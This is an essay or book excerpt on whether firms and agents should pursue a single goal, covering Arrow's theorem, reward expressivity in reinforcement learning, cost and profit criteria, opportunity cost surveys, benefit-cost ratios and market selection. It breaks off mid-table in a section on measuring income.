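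3. Any such group with two or more goals contains a smaller one. Divide it into two parts. Let the goals in one part rank the options A, B, C, those in the other part B, C, A, and those outside the group C, A, B. The whole group ranks B above C, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts A above C, the part with the ranking A, B, C has prevailed, because every other goal ranks C above A. If it doesn't, C is at least as good as A, so B is above A by transitivity. The part with the ranking B, C, A has then prevailed, because every other goal ranks A above B.
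4. Step 2 gives the smaller group power over every pair, and step 3 can then divide it again. This continues until the group consists of one goal.

The three rankings in step 3 produce circular preferences under majority counting. May used the same pattern in an experiment that asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was the most intelligent, another the best-looking and the third the richest, and each beat one of the others on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students had circular preferences, as they would if they had always chosen the partner who was better on two qualities.

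How much the theorem matters to a single agent depends on whether the agent has to meet the theorem's conditions. Voters can change their minds, which is a good reason for an electoral rule to handle any combination of rankings. But the goal of low cost can rank a given set of priced options in only one way. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that wants one rule for many choices among widely varying options, such as a firm that buys deliveries every month. It may not apply to someone making a single choice.

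An agent can also give up completeness. Ranking options by dominance satisfies the other conditions without making any goal a dictator, but it leaves two options unranked when the goals conflict over them.

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to use the size of the differences between options, which his independence condition excludes. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring these differences is not enough. If the agent knows how much faster one delivery is and how much cheaper another is, but cannot compare a day with a dollar, Arrow's result still holds. The agent also needs to compare gains *across* goals. When a day is worth $30, an option that is a day faster ranks higher if it costs $20 more and lower if it costs $50 more. Speed prevails in the first case and cost in the second, so neither is a dictator. The overall ranking is complete and transitive, and how any two options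 rank depends only on those two, provided that the agent doesn't rescale its measures whenever a new offer arrives.

Arrow's theorem thus gives Jensen's conclusion some support that he did not claim. An agent that needs a complete ranking, and can build it only from each goal's separate ranking, will end up following one goal. But if it can compare strengths of preference across goals, it can have a single ranking in which every goal counts.

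### When one reward is enough

Computer scientists ask the same question about the agents they design. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as it can, where reward is a number it receives after each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising the expected sum of these numbers captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward based only on the latest step can represent preferences between possible histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. They must be complete and transitive. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change which is preferred (independence, in a different sense from Arrow's). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and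 C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Finally, an initial step must scale all differences in value between the histories that could follow it by the same factor. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already identified tasks that no reward of this kind can express. One is to take different actions in two situations, regardless of which action is taken in which. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents that violate continuity because one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Such an agent needs two rewards, one of which has strict priority. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists satisficing, strict priority and maximising within constraints among the kinds of goal that a single reward of the usual kind cannot express. Bowling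 and colleagues show that maximising within constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

### Whether the single goal should be market value

Jensen chose market value in opposition to *stakeholder theory*, the view that managers should serve everyone with an interest in the firm, including employees, customers, lenders and local communities. He objected that the theory gives managers no way to decide what to do when these interests conflict. His alternative, "enlightened value maximization", keeps much of the theory's focus on stakeholders but settles conflicts by the firm's long-run value. For example, managers should judge a pay rise by whether it would keep enough skilled workers to add more to that value than it cost.

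The argument from conflicting maxima gives no reason to prefer market value to any other function. Jensen justified that choice by claiming that two centuries of work in economics and finance show that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises its total value. This requires, among other things, that firms pay for the harm they do to others. If a factory can pollute a river for free, maximising its value may make the public worse off, even though its managers have a clear ranking of their options.

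Licht disputes the assumption, behind many arguments for putting shareholders first, that everyone else's claims on a firm are fixed. Shareholders have the *residual claim*, the right to whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else. Maximising the residual makes sense if the other claims are fixed. If a firm earns $10m and owes $5m in wages and $3m to lenders, the residual is $2m. But if the firm has also led its workers to expect secure jobs, without writing this into their contracts, it isn't clear how much it owes them when business is bad, or how large the residual is. Licht concludes that managers have to reconcile several claims continually to keep the firm running. He nonetheless thinks American managers should concentrate on shareholders' wealth, as a second-best policy suited to their country.

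Rogge (2020), in *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth*, rejects Jensen's account of purposeful decisions. He argues that maximisation requires one-dimensional thinking, which managers can't apply to real decisions except in rare cases, such as the sale of a company to the highest bidder. Since it makes no sense to tell people to do what they can't, he concludes that maximising value should not be the general rule. He says managers should consult a "dashboard of indicators" rather than rely on a single measure.

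Rogge bases this on Sen's distinction between *culmination outcomes*, which are final results, and *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the results came about. Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who would like the most comfortable chair but doesn't want to grab it herself. She is delighted if the host leads her to it. She ends up in the same chair either way, but the comprehensive outcomes differ. Similarly, directors may care whether a rise in profit came from a better product or from breaking a promise to suppliers.

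This is a good objection to judging firms by market value alone. It is much weaker against a single ranking, because directors can treat breaking a promise as part of an outcome they rank. A dashboard reminds them what to consider, but when one measure rises and another falls, they still have to decide which matters more. Simon concluded that people who can't find the best option can look for one that is good enough. Rogge's point about human limits supports that conclusion better than it supports the view that managers need no ranking.

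Sen kept maximisation but distinguished the *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. If the directors can't rank two plans but prefer both to all the rest, neither plan is best and both are maximal. They can reasonably choose either, at least in this one decision.

### Firms with one target and firms with several

A single target may also help a firm supervise its staff. Cools and van Praag (2001), in *Meerdere doelstellingen is geen doelstelling* ("Several objectives is no objective"), point out that a manager who misses two targets out of six can excuse himself by pointing to the other four. Staff with many targets may also concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. However, economists who study pay have argued that employees' contracts should include every measure that cheaply adds information about their efforts.

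Cools and van Praag tested these ideas on the 80 or so largest Dutch companies, using annual reports from 1993 and 1997. They counted everything the companies described as a goal, from contributing to a better environment to raising the return on capital by 15 per cent a year. In 1997 the average report contained 21 goals, but only 1.9 had a figure attached. Companies in the top half for share returns averaged 1.5 quantified goals, and those in the bottom half averaged 2.4. In regressions that allowed for company size, market risk and the ratio of book to market value, companies with exactly one quantified goal had returns 0.09 higher in both years, presumably meaning nine percentage points. The number of goals without figures made no difference.

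The paper presents this as support for Jensen, who welcomed it as the first formal test of his claim. The support is modest, since the regressions explained only 14 per cent of the variation in returns in 1997 and 11 per cent in 1993. They also can't show whether a single target improved performance or whether successful companies found it easier to commit themselves to one. The companies with one quantified goal had many other goals too. Their 1997 reports mentioned 21 on average, about as many as everyone else's, and the top half of companies mentioned more goals in total than the bottom half (23 against 17). So the result seems to be about the advantage of one measurable target among many looser aims. It gives even less support to market value, since 85 per cent of the single targets in 1997 were accounting measures such as profit.

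*What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?* (Obloj and Sengul, 2020) compared the goals that French manufacturing firms pursued with their results on each one. For most goals, though not all, firms did better on a measure when they adopted it as a goal, and worse on it the more other goals they pursued at the same time.

Sengul, in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, also reports a benefit. When a firm pursued two goals together, such as efficiency and quality, its results on them moved together more closely than when it pursued them separately. He suggests that such firms may discover changes that improve both, or improve one without worsening the other. Extra goals also did less harm in firms that relied on frequent in-person meetings or performance-related pay, and more harm in firms that relied on information technology to coordinate their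 work.

These findings fit a gradual loss of focus better than Jensen's account of managers left without any objective. A worse result on each measure also doesn't necessarily mean that a firm is worse off. If a firm that has been pursuing low cost adds quality as a second goal, it should expect to spend more on materials and inspection. Whether it is better off depends on how much extra cost it would accept for the improvement in quality, which separate results for cost and quality don't show.

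## Cost as a goal

Low cost is not a precise enough goal on its own, even though cost is a single quantity that accountants already measure in money. An instruction to minimise the cost of deliveries doesn't determine whether McKean's firm should use rail, trucks or air freight, because the firm would spend the least by delivering nothing.

Charles Hitch, whose work McKean's lecture elaborated, found the same flaw in a military problem. One suggested test of how well warships screened a convoy was the probability of keeping enemy submarines out. This test left out the navy's reason for protecting ships, which was to move cargo. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) pointed out that a navy would probably do best on the test by keeping all its ships in harbour. If that were ruled out, it would do best by packing the warships extremely close together, which would leave few screens,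 and perhaps too few to get enough cargo across the Atlantic. Analysts could add a condition about cargo, but Hitch advised them to distrust any test that needs repeated patching to prevent absurd results.

To minimise cost sensibly, an agent has to specify the result it wants, as McKean's managers did when they looked for the cheapest 48-hour service. McKean warned that it is dangerous to define the result by only one dimension, so the managers would also have to specify reliability and the condition of the parts.

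Managers also have to decide how demanding the result should be. Requiring delivery within 24 hours instead of 48 raises the cost from $70 to $160, so managers who set the stricter limit are in effect deciding that the faster service is worth at least $90 more. If they set the limit before seeing the prices, they may not notice this trade-off. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, criticised American defence planning on these grounds. Some people wanted to fix the budget first, and others wanted to establish what the armed forces "really need". He replied that the right budget depends on what it would buy, and that whether a need is worth meeting depends on the cost. An analyst who doesn't know which result the managers want can tell them the cheapest way to achieve each of several results and let them choose.

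### What the firm gives up

Once the managers have fixed the result, they have to decide what counts as a cost. McKean defined the cost of a plan as whatever one gives up to have it. Economists call this *opportunity cost* and usually measure it by the value of the best alternative the agent gives up.

McKean applied the definition to trucks that the firm already owns but isn't using. The part of the purchase price that the firm can't recover by selling them is a *sunk cost*, which is lost whether or not it uses the trucks. If its only alternative is to sell them, using them costs their resale value. If another department could put them to better use, the cost is what they are worth there.

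McKean gave no figures, so suppose the firm paid $40,000 for the trucks and could now sell them for $12,000. A year of deliveries would cost $20,000 in fuel and wages and would wear the trucks out. The railway would carry the same parts for $35,000.

| Amount charged for the trucks | Amount | Total with fuel and wages | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the firm owns them | $0 | $20,000 | Trucks |
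| Purchase price | $40,000 | $60,000 | Rail |
| Resale value | $12,000 | $32,000 | Trucks |
| Value to another department | $18,000 | $38,000 | Rail |

If nobody else in the firm wants the trucks, the right figure is their resale value, and the firm should use them. But suppose another department will have to hire trucks for $18,000 if it can't have these. Using them to carry the parts then saves $15,000 compared with rail but costs the firm $18,000 in hire charges, so it should send the parts by rail. If the firm used the purchase price instead, it would also choose rail, but it would do so even if the other department had no use for the trucks.

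The purchase price does matter for trucks the firm has yet to buy, since it can still keep the money. Their cost is the purchase price minus their resale value at the end. McKean thought that private firms seldom badly misjudge what equipment is worth to other departments, because market prices guide them. He was more concerned about governments, especially armed forces, which own a great deal of equipment that has no market.

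### The concert question

Opportunity cost may be a less exact idea than the trucks suggest, and people may do more than just forget to apply it. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, Ferraro and Taylor (2005) asked 199 economists and doctoral students at a conference in Philadelphia a question adapted from an introductory textbook. You have won a free ticket to see Eric Clapton, which you can't resell. Bob Dylan is playing the same night and is your next-best alternative. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and on any given day you would pay up to $50 to see him. There are no other costs. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton?

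| Answer | Share of respondents | A way to arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25.1% | The Clapton ticket is free |
| $10 | 21.6% | Dylan is worth $50 to you, less the $40 ticket |
| $40 | 25.6% | This is the price of the Dylan ticket |
| $50 | 27.6% | This is what seeing Dylan is worth to you |

Ferraro and Taylor counted $10 as correct. By seeing Clapton you lose an evening worth $50 but keep the $40 you would have spent on it. Their respondents chose this answer least often, and slightly less often than random guessing would predict. Those who had taught introductory economics did hardly better than those who hadn't (22.5 per cent against 19.5). Among 358 undergraduates who had just begun a course, 17.2 per cent of those new to economics answered correctly, but only 7.4 per cent of those who had studied it before. Ferraro and Taylor blamed the teaching. They judged that seven of nine leading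 textbooks didn't explain opportunity cost well enough for a reader to answer the question.

Some economists defended the answer of $50. An article from the IEA, a British think tank, quotes Tyler Cowen as saying that "cost" is a gross term and that adding the word "opportunity" doesn't make it a net one. On this view, the cost of seeing Clapton is the whole $50, and the $40 you save counts separately as a gain. Both methods lead to the same decision. If seeing Clapton is worth *v* dollars to you, you should go when *v* is more than 10 under the net method and when *v* + 40 is more than 50 under the gross method, which is the same condition. Ferraro and Taylor answered that the distinction couldn't excuse the half of their sample who chose $0 or $40.

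Potter and Sanders (2012) went further in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, a reply with the same main title. They argued that all four answers are defensible, because economists have several ways of accounting for opportunity cost, one of which follows from Ferraro and Taylor's own definition. They also pointed out that what people will pay for one thing depends on the substitutes available. They concluded that the question doesn't measure how well economists understand the concept.

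Ferraro and Taylor had already run a second survey that helps separate confusion about the term from mistakes about the choice. They kept the story but asked for the minimum amount you would have to value seeing Clapton in order to choose his concert. This version doesn't mention opportunity cost, so answering it doesn't require an accounting method. Seeing Dylan leaves you $10 better off, so the answer is $10. Allowing for substitutes doesn't change this answer. If Clapton is worth *v* to you, the most you would pay to see Dylan *instead* is 50 − *v*, which is below the $40 ticket price when *v* is above 10.

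Of the 34 economists who answered the new question, 15 (44 per cent) were right. That is about twice the rate in the first survey, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.005), so the term probably caused some of the wrong answers. But more than half were still wrong. Someone who values seeing Clapton at $30 and wrongly thinks the minimum is $40 will buy a ticket for Dylan and end up $20 worse off. The sample was too small, and too different from the first one, to show exactly how many of the original errors were due to the wording.

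The two papers are therefore largely compatible. Potter and Sanders's reply gives good reason to regard "opportunity cost" as underspecified. The term isn't vague, since it has no borderline cases and the figure is exact once somebody states the accounting method. Their reply doesn't explain the second survey, in which economists made errors about a choice whose terms were clear.

O'Donnell (2009), in *The Concept of Opportunity Cost*, argues that people can make the best choice without using the concept. The concertgoer can compare *v* − 0 for Clapton with 50 − 40 for Dylan. The managers with idle trucks can compare two complete plans: use the trucks for parts while the other department hires other trucks, for $38,000 in all, or send the parts by rail for $35,000. They can see that the rail plan is cheaper without asking what the trucks "cost". O'Donnell seems right, but the concept is still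 useful when the managers don't have a complete list of plans, because it reminds them to ask what else they could do with the trucks.

He also reports a more radical doubt from the economist James Buchanan, who held that opportunity cost exists only in the mind of the person choosing and that no outsider can measure it. On that view, no dollar figure is the right answer to the concert question. This would be a serious problem for an accountant estimating what somebody else gave up, but less of one for the managers, who have to judge the alternatives themselves anyway.

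### Average, marginal and shared costs

"Low cost" can also mean low cost per delivery, or low extra cost for one more delivery. Suppose the firm pays $600 a week to lease one truck and employ a driver, however many deliveries they make. Each of the first 20 deliveries costs another $20 in fuel. After that the driver earns overtime, so each further delivery costs $70.

| Deliveries per week | Total cost | Average cost | Cost of one more |
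|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $800 | $80 | $20 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $50 | $70 |
| 30 | $1,700 | $57 | $70 |

The *average cost* is the total divided by the number of deliveries. The *marginal cost* is what one more delivery adds to the total. The total is lowest with no deliveries, the average is lowest at 20 deliveries, and the marginal cost is lowest for each of the first 20 deliveries. An instruction to keep costs low can therefore mean at least three different things.

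Confusing them leads to bad decisions. Suppose the firm makes 20 deliveries a week, and a local courier offers to take five of them for $30 each. The firm would lose money by accepting, because it would pay the courier $150 and save only $100 in fuel, even though $30 is less than its average cost of $50 per delivery. If the courier offered to take all 20 at that price, and the firm could end the lease and the driver's contract, it would save $1,000 and pay $600. The relevant cost is the change in total cost that results from the decision, which depends on how many deliveries the decision covers.

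An essay in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost* quotes a cost accounting paper's view that the most important thing about costs is how much they change with output. The essay also expresses doubt that the total past cost of a single unit of output has any real meaning. Shared costs show why someone might doubt this.

Suppose the truck can serve a mine and a quarry on the same trip. A trip to the mine alone would cost $60, a trip to the quarry alone would cost $50, and a trip to both costs $80. The mine pays $55 and the quarry pays $30, so the firm makes $5 on the joint trip. Adding the quarry to a mine trip costs $20, and adding the mine to a quarry trip costs $30, which together account for $50 of the $80. The other $30 is the cost of making the trip at all, and no fact about the trip determines how to divide it between the two customers.

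An accountant can still divide the $80 by some convention. An equal split assigns each customer $40, which is more than the quarry pays, so the firm might drop the quarry. It would then be spending $60 to serve a mine that pays $55, and might drop the mine too. If the accountant divides by weight, and the mine's parts weigh three times as much, the mine's share is $60 and the mine seems to lose money instead. Either way, the firm could abandon a profitable trip. It can avoid this by checking whether each customer pays more than it adds to the cost, and whether both together pay more than the whole trip costs. Neither check depends on how the accountant divides the $80.

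Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. McKean proposed organising the American defence budget by purpose, with separate totals for deterring nuclear war and for fighting limited wars. But a transport fleet might serve both purposes. He accepted that officials would have to divide shared costs by "crude rules of thumb", or assign them to one purpose and note that the other also benefited. Either method may be good enough to give legislators a rough idea of what each purpose costs, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to drop one, since the fleet would still be needed for the other.

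### The criterion problem

Even with clear definitions of cost, an analyst has to choose a test for comparing options. Hitch and McKean called this the *criterion problem*. A criterion has to weigh the result against the effort. McKean listed several that his firm might use for its deliveries, including the highest expected profit, the most revenue for a given cost, the lowest cost for a given revenue and the most deliveries for a given cost.

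These criteria can favour different methods. With $1,400 a week, the firm could send 35 deliveries by rail or 20 by truck. Rail is best if the criterion is the number of deliveries for a given cost, but trucks are best if only deliveries within 48 hours count. The managers might prefer to compare profits directly, but they can seldom predict confidently how a faster service will affect sales. "Highest profit" is also unclear when profits are uncertain, as the next section explains.

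Hitch considered the choice of criterion the central problem of operations research. In his experience, a study's results depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, although analysts spent much more time debating the model. He described two ways analysts avoided the problem. Some let the client choose the criterion, which he compared to a scientist letting a customer define the scientific question. Others ran the calculation with every criterion they could think of and recommended whichever option won most often. Hitch called this "misplaced democracy", because it assumes all criteria are equally good. An analyst who tested the delivery methods on cost per delivery, cost per tonne and cost per mile would be counting much the same consideration three times.

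Hitch also criticised how analysts measured effort. Many scientists and engineers were uncomfortable measuring it in money and preferred something more tangible, such as hours of work or tons of steel. But if McKean's managers minimised the hours their own staff spent on deliveries, they might send everything by air at $160. Money combines hours, fuel and equipment in one figure. Hitch thought analysts went wrong more often by failing to use money than by using it too much, though he added that money costs are irrelevant in many military problems.

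He admitted that nobody had a general theory of how to choose the best criterion, but thought analysts often knew enough to distinguish good ones from very bad ones. There was still no general method six decades later, when Watts studied historical attempts to solve the problem in military strategy. His *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* concluded that the choice would remain partly subjective. Analysts can still reject some criteria without a general theory, such as a test that is easiest to pass by keeping the fleet in harbour.

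### Gains per dollar

McKean's general advice was to maximise gains *minus* costs, because the popular method of choosing the option with the most gain per dollar can select the one with the smaller net gain. Suppose one option brings a gain of $10,000 at a cost of $2,000, and another brings a gain of $100,000 at a cost of $40,000. The first returns $5 for every $1 spent and the second only $2.50, but the first leaves the firm $8,000 better off and the second leaves it $60,000 better off. If the firm can afford either but can do only one, and has no better use for the money, it should choose the second.

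In *Criteria for the Selection of Water-Resource Projects*, McKean (1955) criticised American government agencies for ranking irrigation and flood-control projects by their ratio of benefits to costs. He compared two imaginary projects, each requiring a $10 million investment written off over ten years.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits per year | $15m | $5m |
| Running costs per year | $4m | $0 |
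| Investment written off per year | $1m | $1m |
| Benefits divided by costs | 3 | 5 |
| Benefits minus costs | $10m | $4m |

The agencies' method favours project B, but over ten years A yields a net gain of $100 million and B only $40 million, if we ignore when the returns arrive. The ratio also depends on how an accountant treats running costs. Subtracting them from benefits instead of counting them as costs raises A's ratio to 11 to 1 and leaves B's at 5 to 1, which reverses the ranking. The difference between benefits and costs is the same either way.

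A project can also have a good ratio overall even though part of it isn't worth its cost. A plan for a reservoir, levees and an improved river channel in California's Santa Maria valley had an official ratio of 1.87 to 1. By the official estimates, the reservoir alone would prevent $200,000 of flood damage a year, and the whole plan would prevent $600,000. The levees and channel therefore added $400,000 a year in benefits, but they added $446,000 in costs. McKean recommended testing each major part, and each increase in size, by what it adds to benefits and to costs.

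Ratios also lose information about the separate quantities. McKean described the motorcycle policeman's criterion as, in effect, the ratio of the car's speed to his own. The ratio would double if the car sped up from 60 to 120 miles an hour while he was doing 70, or if the car stayed at 60 while he slowed from 70 to 35. He couldn't tell from the ratio alone which had happened, and he guessed wrong.

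A ratio still gives the right answer in some cases. If two options have the same cost or the same gain, the one with the higher ratio also has the larger net gain. Projects A and B needed equal investments, so ranking them by net gain per dollar *invested* would have put A first.

A ratio can also be the right test when money is short and the agent can repeat the smaller option. Suppose the firm has 40 to spend. If it can carry out the option that costs 2 up to twenty times, it would gain 200, compared with 100 from the larger option. Even if it can carry out the smaller option only once, it should still choose that option if the remaining 38 would bring in more than 90 elsewhere. This doesn't contradict McKean's advice, provided that costs mean opportunity costs. If the 40 spent on the larger option could have produced 200, the larger option's opportunity cost is 200, which is more than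 it gains.

### Departments with their own tests

Even a single firm faces the question of whose costs to count. Its directors can't compare every delivery method, machine and advertisement themselves, so they leave most choices to departments. McKean called this *sub-optimisation*, meaning that someone below the top level chooses from a narrow range of options. He noted that individuals do something similar when they set a budget for clothes and later choose a pair of shoes without reconsidering what they spend on food.

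A department can do well by its own criterion while making the firm worse off. Suppose the manager of the leased truck has to keep the average cost of a delivery as low as possible. The manager will stop at 20 deliveries a week, where the average is $50. But if each delivery earns the firm $90 before transport costs, the firm nets $800 from 20 deliveries and $1,000 from 30, so it earns $200 a week less when the manager meets the target. McKean gave the similar example of a foreman who minimises the number of rejected parts. The foreman could reach zero rejects by making nothing, just as the navy could avoid submarines by staying in harbour. McKean's other examples were a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense and a government office that judges itself by letters written per typist.

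A department may also overlook costs and benefits that fall on the rest of the firm. If the firm starts to send parts by truck, its other goods may have to travel in partly filled railway wagons, at a higher rate. If the delivery department saves $10,000 a year but the rest of the firm pays an extra $15,000, the firm's total costs rise by $5,000 a year. Trucks can also benefit the rest of the firm. Owning them might give it a wider choice of sites for a new factory, which could reduce production costs.

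Firms can impose costs on society in the same way. They can also create benefits they don't receive, as when they train machinists who later work elsewhere. McKean's example of such a cost was a factory that burns soft coal. The factory pays for the coal, while its neighbours pay higher laundry bills and perhaps doctors' bills. Whether the coal is cheap therefore depends on whose costs the person choosing it counts. Whether the factory *should* count its neighbours' costs is a question about its goals or legal duties, which more accurate accounts won't settle.

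McKean (1957) argues in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* that a large organisation has to divide its problems into manageable parts, and that doing so creates a risk that the criteria used for those parts will conflict. He advises departments to use the test that top executives would choose if they examined the problem themselves. This requires a department to know a good deal about the aims of the whole organisation, but it doesn't have to solve all of the organisation's problems.

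Another remedy is to charge departments for what they use. If the delivery department has to pay $18,000 for the idle trucks, their value to another department, it will choose rail without needing to know the other department's plans. The American armed forces were already experimenting with such charges, and the Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of giving them away. McKean thought the results would depend on what was for sale. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance have a reason to look after them, which is what the Defense Department wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, they might try to save money on weapons, which the Department would not want.

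## Profit as a goal

McKean's firm could minimise its spending by delivering nothing, but it couldn't maximise its profit that way. Profit is the revenue from the result minus the cost of achieving it, so it avoids the main defect of low cost as a goal. It is also a single number, which is what Jensen wanted managers to have. But a manager who is told to maximise profit still has to know which year's profit matters, how much risk to take and what to count as profit. If the firm has several owners, they may want different things.

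### Profits now and profits later

Suppose the firm is choosing between two plans. The steady plan brings a profit of $100,000 this year and $100,000 next year. The growth plan brings $60,000 this year and $150,000 next year. The growth plan earns $10,000 more in total, but most of its profit comes in the second year.

Firms usually use a *discount rate* to compare plans that earn profits in different years. At a rate of 10 per cent, a firm treats $110 next year as equal to $100 now, so it divides next year's profit by 1.1 before adding it to this year's. The sum is the plan's *present value*.

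| Plan | This year | Next year | Present value at 10% | At 25% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $100,000 | $100,000 | $190,900 | $180,000 | **$171,400** |
| Growth | $60,000 | $150,000 | **$196,400** | $180,000 | $167,100 |

The growth plan earns $40,000 less than the steady plan this year and $50,000 more next year, which is a return of 25 per cent. It is therefore the better plan only if the discount rate is below 25 per cent. A manager whose bonus depends only on this year's profit would choose the steady plan whatever the rate.

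Financial markets can sometimes supply the rate. Hicks (1939), in *Value and Capital*, argued that a businessman should maximise the present value of his expected net receipts, because a higher present value lets him spend as much as before at every date and have something left over. Suppose the firm's owner can borrow and lend at 10 per cent. Even if she needs $100,000 this year, she should choose the growth plan, because she can borrow $40,000 now and repay $44,000 next year. That leaves her with $100,000 this year and $106,000 next year, which is better than the steady plan however impatient she is.

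The argument fails if she can't borrow and lend at the same rate. If the bank charges her 30 per cent, she will repay $52,000 and have only $98,000 left next year. If it pays her 5 per cent on savings, she can't match the growth plan by saving under the steady plan either, because saving $40,000 leaves her with only $142,000 next year. Her choice then depends on how much she wants the money this year, which the instruction to maximise profit doesn't specify.

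### Uncertain profits

In the early 1940s the economist Gerhard Tintner argued that it makes no sense to maximise profit when profits are uncertain. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, thought this was the only really damaging attack on the idea of profit maximisation. In his version, the argument has three steps:

1. Under uncertainty, each option has a range of possible profits, and nobody can foresee which of them will occur.
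2. The ranges overlap, so whichever option the agent chooses, another might have earned more.
3. No option is therefore the one with the maximum profit, and the agent can only choose the range of profits it prefers.

Suppose the firm can sign one of two contracts. The safe contract will bring a profit of either $81,000 or $121,000, and the risky contract will bring either nothing or $256,000. For each contract, the two outcomes are equally likely. The risky contract has the higher average profit, $128,000 against $101,000, but also the larger spread. Alchian called it "nonsensical" to ask which of two such options is the maximum. People can sensibly ask which contract would have earned more once the results are in, but the manager has to choose before then.

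Step 3 is slightly too strong, because one option can be certain to earn more than another even though their ranges overlap. Suppose one contract brings $40,000 if demand is weak and $120,000 if it is strong, while another brings $50,000 and $130,000 in the same conditions. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the second contract earns $10,000 more in either case, so a manager can choose it by dominance, without needing an attitude to risk. Tintner's argument applies when each option does better in some circumstances.

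The standard reply is that expected utility supplies the missing preference. An agent with a utility for each level of profit can rank any two ranges by their average utility. For instance, a cautious owner's utility might be the square root of profit in thousands of dollars. The safe contract then has possible utilities of 9 and 11, which average 10, and the risky contract has 0 and 16, which average 8, so this owner chooses the safe one. An owner who cares only about average profit chooses the risky one.

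Alchian had accepted that a preference over ranges of profit would avoid the difficulty, but wrote that economists were still looking for the right criterion. He objected that using the average ignores the spread. Economists could instead use the *certainty equivalent*, the sure profit that the agent would find as good as the gamble, but he complained that this "assumes the answer". The certainty equivalents here are $100,000 for the safe contract and $64,000 for the risky one, and nobody could calculate them without already knowing the owner's attitude to risk.

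Both sides seem to be partly right. Expected utility gives an agent a coherent way to choose between uncertain profits, so the goal is not meaningless. But the agent has to supply the attitude to risk, because "maximise profit" doesn't specify one. The goal is therefore underspecified, and "maximise average profit" is only one way to complete it. Milton Friedman thought that ranking by averages probably suited firms better than individuals.

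### Whether markets select profit maximisers

In Alchian's own solution, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever they are trying to do. A firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, so to survive it must make a *positive* profit but need not maximize it.

He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be after a while, although none of them planned anything. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the traffic pattern will change although no driver changes course.

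Even a long record of success may be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a few of their heirs would be. A century-old company is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless one knows how many companies started when it did.

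Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms which don't maximise their expected returns will tend to lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they were maximisers. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested this reasoning with a mathematical model. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, its owner decides how much risk to take and how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected present value of the payouts.

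They proved that a profit-maximising firm will eventually fail with probability 1. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so beyond a certain level a dollar is worth more to investors than to the firm. A profit-maximising owner pays out everything above that level. The firm's reserves therefore never grow beyond it, and a long enough run of losses will use them up.

In a simplified example, a firm's capital grows by $1 million in a good year and shrinks by $1 million in a bad one, and 60 per cent of years are good. If the owner pays out everything above $3 million, three bad years in a row are enough to ruin the firm. The chance of that in any given three years is only 6.4 per cent, but it is bound to happen eventually. If the owner never paid out anything, a firm that started with $3 million would have only a 30 per cent chance of ever failing. Investors would have no reason to fund such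 a firm, but Dutta and Radner showed that a firm can pay out a steady amount below its average earnings and still have some chance of surviving for ever.

Such firms can also attract investors if the market rate of return is below the most that the best projects could earn. After a long time, practically none of the surviving firms in the model are profit maximisers. The maximisers paid their investors more, in present value, and failed partly because they had already handed over the money. Survival and profit can therefore be different goals, so one can't infer from a firm's survival that it maximised profit. The model assumes that investors are all alike and indifferent to risk, and that a firm can't raise new money when its capital runs out, so although it refutes the general argument, it doesn't establish how real markets work.

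Economists also assume that firms maximise profit because the assumption is simple and often predicts well. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, compared it to a theory of how drivers overtake. The driver in the theory estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, while a real driver just judges the situation as a whole. In fog, the theory correctly predicts slower traffic and more accidents, but it doesn't predict that any particular driver will slow down. It may fail altogether if there are only a few cars on the road. Likewise, Machlup thought the profit assumption worked best for predicting how large numbers of competing firms respond to a change.

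This is a reasonable defence of the assumption, but it doesn't help the managers. An economist can predict that higher fuel prices will reduce deliveries by truck without knowing any firm's discount rate or attitude to risk, but a manager choosing between the safe contract and the risky one needs to know both for their own firm.

### Measuring income

A firm may not have a single correct profit figure for a year, even after the year is over. Hicks approached the problem through personal income. He thought people calculate income to learn how much they can consume without becoming poorer. He therefore defined a person's weekly income as the most that person can consume during the week and still expect to be as well off at the end as at the start.

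The difficulty is what "worse off" means. Suppose someone has savings of $1,000, which will earn 10 per cent interest this year and 5 per cent in every later year. She spends money at the end of each year, and prices rise by 2 per cent a year. Her income this year depends on which of Hicks's definitions she uses:

| What she wants to maintain | Income this year |
|---|---|
| The money value of her savings | $100 |
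| The amount of money she can spend each year | $52 |
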